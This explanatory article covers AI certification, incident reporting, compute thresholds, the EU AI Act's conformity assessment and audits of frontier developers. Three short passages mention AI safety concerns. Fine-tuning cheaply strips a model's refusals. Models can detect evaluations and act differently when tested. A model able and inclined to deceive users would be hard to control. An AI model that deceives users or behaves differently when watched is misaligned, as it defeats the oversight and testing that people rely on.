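# Certifying AI systems, reporting AI incidents and limiting AI capabilities in high-risk domains

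## What do certification, incident reporting and capability limits mean for AI?

Certification, incident reporting and capability limits are tools that governments use, or propose to use, on dangerous artificial intelligence. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Incident reporting means telling an authority when a system has caused harm or come close to it. A capability limit is any measure that stops a system from having or displaying a given ability, or from being used for a given purpose. Regulators have long used the same tools in aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

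An airliner is subject to certification, incident reporting and capability limits. Before a new design carries passengers, an aviation authority must examine it against published airworthiness rules and issue a type certificate. Once the aircraft is in service, crews, airlines and manufacturers report occurrences ranging from a cracked bracket to two planes passing too close. In the United States, NASA runs one reporting channel for the aviation regulator and keeps the reports confidential (Bommasani, Singer et al., *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Limits on speed, weight and altitude apply throughout the aircraft's life, even before certification. An experimental aircraft in the US needs a special certificate even for test flights and operates under special restrictions (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

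AI models fit this scheme less well than aircraft do. Anderljung and colleagues, 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, give several reasons. A model can develop dangerous abilities that its developer neither expects nor notices, so an examination before release may miss them. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model. Once someone steals the trained parameters or the developer publishes them, no authority can withdraw the model from use. A type certificate also covers a fixed design, whereas people keep modifying a model after its release. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model emerges.

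### Who checks, and what failure costs

Certification, audit and licensing differ in who checks an AI system, what the checker compares it with, and what happens to a developer that fails the check. People debating AI often don't distinguish between the three.

| Form of check | Who checks | Against what | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The developer | A law, a standard or the developer's own policy | Nothing at first; possibly a penalty if an authority later finds the declaration false |
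| Registration | An authority, mainly for completeness | A list of required details | A penalty for staying off the register |
| Audit | An examiner, usually from outside the company | Criteria fixed in advance | A critical report; anything further depends on law or contract |
| Certification | An authorised body | The requirements of a law or standard | No certificate, or the loss of one |
| Licence | A public authority | Legal conditions for the activity | The developer may not carry on the activity |

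Real schemes mix certification, licensing and registration. An airliner's type certificate also works as a licence, because no airline may carry passengers on a design without one. A certificate for an AI product works this way only where a law requires one for sale. Otherwise, a developer without one loses some reputation and perhaps some customers. Registration can also bring further obligations. The US programme that registers people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins also imposes handling rules, security assessments and inspections.

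Self-declaration is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to evade. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the rule.

Licensing has the advantage of applying before harm occurs, whereas fines and public reprimands come afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one at all. The argument for licensing development is that a model can do damage before release, if it is stolen or through the company's own internal use. They also acknowledge that licensing has drawbacks. A regulator without enough expertise may end up depending on the companies it regulates, heavy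 requirements can entrench the largest firms, and rules written too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A reporting rule needs a definition of what people must report. The most widely shared one for AI comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, or a circumstance or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

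- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to any of the same harms. In the OECD's vocabulary, a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is therefore a hazard and not an incident. Aviation, by contrast, calls a near-collision an incident and a crash an accident.

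Perset and Aranda rank serious incidents above ordinary ones, and disasters above both. A serious incident involves, for instance, a death or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, while a disaster may exceed a community's capacity to cope. Their definitions are broad. Use includes deliberate misuse, and training a model on protected material could be an incident even before anyone releases the model. Hazards can include features of a system's design or training as well as discrete events.

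A definition this broad works better as shared vocabulary than as a legal duty. If a law required developers to report every such hazard, almost any known flaw would qualify, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that over-inclusive criteria in other industries have sometimes buried useful reports among unimportant ones. They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in. But a rule limited to actual harm would exclude events like near-collisions between aircraft, which aviation authorities can learn from without anyone having died. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine cases from safety-critical industries, therefore treats how far a risk has materialised as a design choice separate from the type of incident.

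### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what stops it

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it do so, while a propensity is something it tends to do in ordinary operation. A model can easily have one without the other. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a model would become extremely hard to control only if it had both the ability and the propensity to deceive its users. A safeguard blocks harmful use of an ability that the model still has. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering its answers.

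The speed an airliner's engines can produce is a capability, and the plane's tendency to pitch upward at low speed is a propensity. Flight software that overrides a pilot's dangerous command is a safeguard, and removing it would leave the engines as powerful as before.

Safeguards on AI models can be easy to remove. In a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre noted that a few hundred dollars of further training can modify a model that cost tens of millions to build, and that such training easily removes its refusals. He was explaining a clause in Executive Order 14110 that counted a model as dangerous based on its abilities, even if the developer had added safeguards. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The ease of removal matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and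 change. If the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers, an attacker has to get around the safeguards from outside.

A test can prove that a model has a capability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out. Bommasani and colleagues describe the available techniques for this as limited. Propensities are hard to test for a different reason. Models can often detect an evaluation, and they may then behave differently from how they would in real use.

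### Two meanings of "high-risk"

The term "high-risk system" has two meanings. The EU's AI Act uses it for systems that people put to sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or operating critical infrastructure. It can also mean a system with the potential for mass harm, whatever its owner uses it for. The US frontier laws take this second approach (a frontier model is, roughly, one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models). So did the Biden order, whose criteria included substantially helping non-experts to obtain biological or chemical weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks.

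Both positions had advocates at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged Congress to regulate "specific use cases" rather than the technology itself. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool can produce a joke or an election fraud, and that she did not see how a rule based on use could separate the two. Her objection is strong for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. It is much weaker for a program that only ranks job applicants, which could never help anyone build a weapon but can still treat thousands of people unjustly.

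A law can address both sensitive uses of AI and the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's law does, using the term "high-risk" only for the uses and "systemic risk" for the models.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

To decide which general-purpose models fall under the stricter rules, legislators have mostly relied on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens gives

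6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That hypothetical model would be above the EU's threshold but below the one used in the United States. The AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model based on other evidence, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The laws of California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations.

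The Biden order also set an interim threshold of 10^26 for reporting to the government, and a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Both thresholds lapsed when the order was revoked. The argument for a lower biological threshold is that narrow models can be dangerous even when they are small. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that identified over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for toxicity.

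Compute has practical advantages as a measure. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate it before training starts, that there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of people affected is known only after release, so both come too late for any duty about how a company trains its model.

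Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, for reasons the same paper lists. Models for text, images and other data need very different amounts. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute required for a given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Developers have shifted some of the work from training to use, with models spending longer on each answer, and a training threshold does not count that compute. A smaller model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, which makes it unclear how much compute to attribute to the smaller model. Training compute also does not reflect how many people use a model or what for. EU legislators anticipated part of the problem. Their statement on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page says that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks of ability should supplement it.

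Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to find the models that deserve a closer look. Some respondents to a draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but everyone who raised the subject accepted that the thresholds had significant flaws. Using compute as a filter seems right, since it is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies to question but a weak one for deciding what a model may do.

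### From licensing to "trust but verify"

The American debate began with licensing. At the May 2023 hearing Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Montgomery thought existing regulators could do the job. *Certified Safe* (2024) records further support for licensing from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who drafted a framework for a law. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the systems of the day. Congress passed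 no licensing law, and when Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his earlier position.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models. It would also have obliged companies to be able to switch off models under their direct control, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed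 in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to leave many uses of large ones alone. Newsom agreed, however, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he requested the study that became the California Report of June 2025. Its principle was "trust but verify", which meant relying on companies' expertise but checking their claims through published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harm. California put the idea into law later that year with SB 53, and New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026) describes the Californian law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and public bodies test their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen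 the system of evaluation and assessment on which that testing depends.

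## How does an AI system get certified in the European Union?

Most high-risk AI systems in the European Union will go on sale without certification by an outside body. Under the AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) usually checks the system, signs a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements and applies the CE mark, which toys and kettles also carry. Outside certification is required only for some biometric systems and for AI in certain products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

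None of these checks is compulsory yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before most of those duties were due to start. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment or electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

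Suppose a company sells grid operators a program that reads temperature and load sensors on transformers and disconnects a transformer before it overheats and catches fire.

### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which groups uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The critical infrastructure entry covers safety components in the supply of electricity, so the company has to determine whether its program is one.

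The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The transformer program qualifies on both grounds. A program that forecasts tomorrow's demand so that the operator can buy power cheaply is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but a bad enough forecast could contribute to a blackout, and blackouts endanger people. The new text does not specify how indirect the danger may be. Legislators said they were worried that the old definition covered too many systems, which suggests a narrow reading.

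The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, rule out some ways of avoiding the classification. The company could not avoid it by having an engineer approve every disconnection, because human involvement does not change what the program is for. Splitting the program into several smaller ones would not work either, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. The intended purpose determines the classification before the system is sold, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

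Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but not if it profiles the applicants. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasoning and register the system. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the Commission tried and failed to abolish the registration duty through the Omnibus, although legislators shortened the form. The transformer program could hardly qualify for the exemption, since it acts directly on the grid.

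### The requirements

Once a system is high-risk, Articles 9 to 15 set seven requirements for it.

| Article | What the Act requires | What this could mean for the transformer program |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | The provider identifies, tests and reduces risks throughout the system's life | Weighing a missed fire against a needless power cut |
| 10. Data | Training and test data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | Including heatwaves, ageing transformers and faulty sensors |
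| 11. Technical documentation | The provider documents, before sale, how the system meets the requirements | Describing the design, data, test results and known limits |
| 12. Records | The system logs events automatically | Storing the readings behind each disconnection |
| 13. Information | The provider gives users clear instructions | Naming the transformer types on which the company tested the program |
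| 14. Human oversight | People can understand the system, monitor it and intervene | Letting a control-room engineer reverse a disconnection |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs well enough for its purpose and resists errors and attacks | Coping with broken sensors and forged readings |

The requirements contain no numbers. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify how many overheating transformers the program may miss. Either the provider or the people who write technical standards must set that limit.

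Article 17 adds a requirement for the company itself. It must run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, later changes and monitoring, with named people responsible for them. The Act scales this duty to the provider's size. The Omnibus also lets many small and medium-sized companies meet parts of it in a simplified way, an option that the original Act gave only to microenterprises. Small and medium-sized companies may use a shorter form for the technical documentation too, which notified bodies have to accept. (A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products or systems under EU law.)

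### Who assesses the system

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements. Article 43 provides three routes, depending on the type of system.

The transformer program goes through self-assessment, like all the other Annex III systems outside biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to check whether the program meets Articles 9 to 15. Finally, it confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. No outsider runs the program at any step, so how thoroughly it is tested depends on how careful the company is.

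A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identify people at a distance or infers their emotions, may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has followed only part of them, it must use a notified body unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications and the provider applies those. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can also demand the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. A public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system.

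AI in a product such as a medical device is certified through the product's existing procedure. The notified body that examines a scanner also checks whether the scanner's AI meets Articles 9 to 15, so the manufacturer needs one assessment instead of two. Although the Omnibus generally aimed to simplify the rules, it broadened this examination somewhat to include the manufacturer's quality management system for AI, with periodic checks afterwards. Including AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow harmonised standards, and manufacturers keep that option if they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements.

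The Act applies directly to toys, radio equipment and medical devices, but for cars, aircraft and trains, the EU sets the AI requirements through each sector's own legislation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. The Omnibus moved machinery into this second group, so the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### From the declaration to the next assessment

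After a successful self-assessment, the transformer company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the program's compliance. It keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years and applies the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software. If a notified body assessed the system, the body's identification number follows the mark. The transformer program will have no number, and this is the only visible sign to a buyer that nobody outside the company checked it.

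Most providers of Annex III systems then register them in an EU database. Providers of critical infrastructure systems register them at national level instead, so the public will not find those systems in the EU database.

The company's duties continue after the sale. It must follow a written plan for collecting data on how the program performs in real substations, and it must report serious incidents. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a voluntary template. National authorities supervise the program. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, but it left supervision of systems in critical infrastructure to the member states.

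If the company makes a "substantial modification", it has to repeat the conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. If the program keeps learning from new sensor data, the resulting changes do not require a new assessment as long as the company described them in advance and they stay within the documented limits. Extending the program from transformers to high-voltage cables would almost certainly require one. This approach suits software much better than a certificate for one fixed version, although much depends on how widely a provider may set the limits.

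The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. The Omnibus clarified that selling a single unit before then secures this exemption for the whole type and model. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it may keep selling the same version for years without any conformity assessment. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for a private grid operator have no such deadline. The rule avoids recalls of products that were lawful when sold. It also rewards companies for selling early and then leaving the design unchanged, which seems a poor incentive for software that protects a power grid.

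### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write at the European Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC have run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, since June 2021, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. When a draft is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

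The citation gives the standard legal force. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). They can still prove otherwise, but the provider no longer has to argue from first principles that its data are representative or its accuracy appropriate. Providers may show compliance without using the standard, but this takes more work and offers less certainty.

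The first standard of this kind for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The presumption extends only to Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The transformer company could use the standard to show with some confidence that its procedures are in order, but would gain no presumption that the program itself is accurate, secure or open to human control. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging belong to a wider set that CEN and CENELEC have yet to complete.

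The lack of these standards matters most for biometrics. A provider that wants to assess its own biometric system needs standards for Articles 9 to 15, and a standard for Article 17 does not help. If those standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no specifications in their place, a notified body will have to assess every new biometric system in Annex III.

Notified bodies are also late. In the Omnibus, legislators cited the slow establishment of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks as a reason for the postponement, and they added some remedies. Organisations that already assess medical devices or other products may also assess the AI in them if an earlier examination confirmed their independence and competence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and can make a single application where the product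 law allows it. A new list of codes specifies which technologies each body is competent to assess, from expert systems to "Agentic AI".

The transitional arrangement for existing notified bodies covers only AI in products. There is no equivalent for biometrics, where the duties begin eight months earlier than for products. Assessors may therefore be hardest to find for the Annex III systems that most need outside assessment.

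### Why general-purpose models get no certificate

A large language model goes through none of these steps, since the conformity assessment in Article 43 applies only to AI systems and not to the models inside them. The practical reason is that an assessor can't judge whether a general-purpose model is accurate enough until someone decides what to use it for, whereas they can judge whether the transformer program is accurate enough to prevent fires.

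Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. For models with systemic risk, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 operations, developers must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

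A Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework, the document that explains how it manages severe risks. The study, published in October 2026, more than a year after the Code, focuses on assigning roles because that part needed the most clarification.

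Signing the Code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus states that codes of practice create no such presumption and have "limited legal effect". Developers can still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

The Commission checks models mostly after their release, and developers do not need its approval beforehand. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine the developer. It can also order restrictions on a model. The Commission never declares a model acceptable and can question its acceptability for as long as it is in use.

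Both sets of rules apply when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model. If the transformer program relied on a commercial language model to interpret maintenance notes, the program's provider would have to show that the whole program met Articles 9 to 15, which it could hardly do without the model developer's help. The Act therefore requires the two to agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply, and the Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

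### Complaints about self-assessment and about cost

In a well-known critique of the draft Act, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that under this arrangement providers would assess nearly all high-risk systems themselves, and that the important decisions would move from legislators to private standards bodies. They added that civil-society groups have little influence in these bodies and that the European Parliament cannot veto their work.

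The objection is stronger for some choices than for others. Engineers are the right people to decide how hot a transformer may become, because that is largely an engineering question. But how much more often a recruitment program may wrongly reject women than men is a question about fairness. If the Act gives no figure, a committee or a company will choose one, and the rejected applicants will have had no say in it.

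JTC 21 includes experts from society and academia as well as industry, and anyone suitable can apply through a national standards body. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission said that it reviews each standard before citing it. It can cite a standard with restrictions if part of the text is inadequate. These controls are real, but they come at the end of the process, when a Commission that has waited years for a standard will be reluctant to send it back.

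Rushing the standards has made the problem worse. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described an "exceptional and temporary measure" that lets delayed AI standards skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation has gone well. Comments from that consultation are left for the next version, even though the first can already acquire legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that concern about the process persists.

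The best defence of self-assessment is practical. Notified bodies are already scarce, so requiring one for every Annex III system would cause long delays, probably without adding much expert scrutiny. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, as Mondaq notes. But fines only deter providers if authorities check for violations, and the national authorities have been late too. Critical infrastructure seems a reasonable early candidate for outside assessment, because one undetected fault in software that protects an electricity supply could affect many thousands of people.

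Companies make the opposite complaint, that the procedure costs too much and its rules arrive too late to follow. The legislators largely agreed, writing in the Omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected" and that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. But they blamed missing standards and authorities, and left the seven requirements mostly as they were. Missing standards are a better argument for postponing the Act's requirements than for weakening them, because a company with no standard to follow has to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears.

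The Omnibus also reduces duplication. Where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which overlapping duties it will limit. The drawback to these savings is that the Act will not require anyone to test or document high-risk systems for another sixteen months in sensitive uses and another twelve in products. Older models that remain unchanged are also exempt.

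The two complaints conflict most directly over standards. Wider consultation would address the worry about private rule-making but lengthen the wait that companies object to. Publishing a quality management standard first and dealing with comments later is tolerable, because a company can revise its procedures fairly cheaply. Doing the same with standards on data quality or human oversight would be much harder to defend, because companies will design their systems around the first version and resist changing them for the second.

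## Who audits the developers of the most capable models?

Nobody can certify a general-purpose model for every possible use, but an auditor can examine the company that builds it. Illinois is the only US state to have made such audits mandatory, starting on 1 January 2028. California has passed rules for the auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Several large developers have voluntarily promised to let outsiders examine them.

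These audits largely check a developer's records against its promises. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and to show the results to a senior committee before release. An auditor would ask for the test records and compare the dates. The auditor might find that the tests covered an earlier version than the one released, or that the committee saw only a favourable summary. The auditor could check all this without using the model, but an evaluator would have to test the model to find out whether it can help someone make a weapon. Some organisations do both jobs, and people often use "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably.

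Auditors may also need to understand what motivates a company's staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommends examining the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). For example, a test team whose bonuses depend on a launch date has an incentive to test less thoroughly.

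### Certificates for management systems

AI developers can apply for an outside certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. It covers "AI management systems", the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained such a certificate.

To qualify, an organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of the organisation's AI and its possible effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to deal with them. They compare these measures with a list of 38 controls annexed to the standard, on matters such as data quality and dealings with suppliers, and must justify leaving any out. The organisation must then monitor how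 well the management system works, audit itself at intervals and correct any faults it finds.

A companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the companies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, such as what auditors must know about the technology and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it. Auditors carry out the first audit in two stages, reviewing the organisation's documents and then checking whether its staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

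An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the organisation's procedures and doesn't establish that any model is safe. The standard has no test for dangerous abilities and no maximum level of risk. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, and the auditor checks that it applies them. Two developers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one would release a model that the other would withhold. Because the organisation also chooses the scope, a certificate might cover its commercial service but not the laboratory training its next model. A bank buying customer-service software can reasonably take the certificate as a sign of an orderly supplier, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk.

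### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. It applies to companies that have trained a frontier model and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as the risk of a single event that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Companies must review the framework at least annually, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the results of their safety assessments.

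New York's RAISE Act requires a similar framework from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 does so from 1 January 2028. According to National Law Review, the Illinois framework must cover, among many other topics, the use of outside evaluators, protection against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of using frontier models inside the company.

These laws make developers' voluntary promises enforceable. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones. "We will not release a model that scores above 20% on this test" is much easier to enforce than "we will apply appropriate mitigations". The framework duty on its own may therefore do more to encourage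 developers to word their promises carefully than to make them act more cautiously.

Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check whether a developer keeps its promises. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. The Legislature exempted these assessments from the state's public records law, so the state receives information from the companies that the public does not.

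### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to retain an independent third party to audit them every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of a company becoming a large frontier developer. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. It evaluates whether the company has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to obtain an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

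An audit like this can expose a gap between a company's published rules and its conduct, which outsiders can otherwise learn about only from a leak or an accident. It may reveal little about whether the rules are good enough, because the law specifies which topics a framework must cover but largely lets the company decide how much risk to accept. A developer that openly tolerates a high level of risk could pass by following its framework exactly, while a more cautious competitor could receive a worse report for missing one of its own deadlines.

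In its June 2026 policy framework, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic proposed that a qualified evaluator read the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. This requires far more of the evaluator than checking compliance does, and two competent evaluators might well disagree, but it addresses the question that worries people most, which is how great the risk is.

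### California's rules for auditors

California has started by passing laws about the auditors. Governor Newsom signed two, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because SB 813 expressly states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It would include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. A laboratory test of a model's capabilities might fall outside the definition, so an evaluator who only runs such tests may not have to register.

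Each audit report must state:

- the scope, objectives and results of the audit, with supporting documents;
- how the company should correct any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit.

The auditor also signs a statement that the audit complied with the law, and keeps the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. According to Mondaq, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. An auditor also may not do the audit if it has financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

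Legislators relaxed one of these rules, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit. This makes it easier to recruit from a small pool of experts, but auditors can now hope for a job offer soon after they finish.

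SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, who may apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to become independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider factors including the auditor's technical staff, methods and independence. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end the designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

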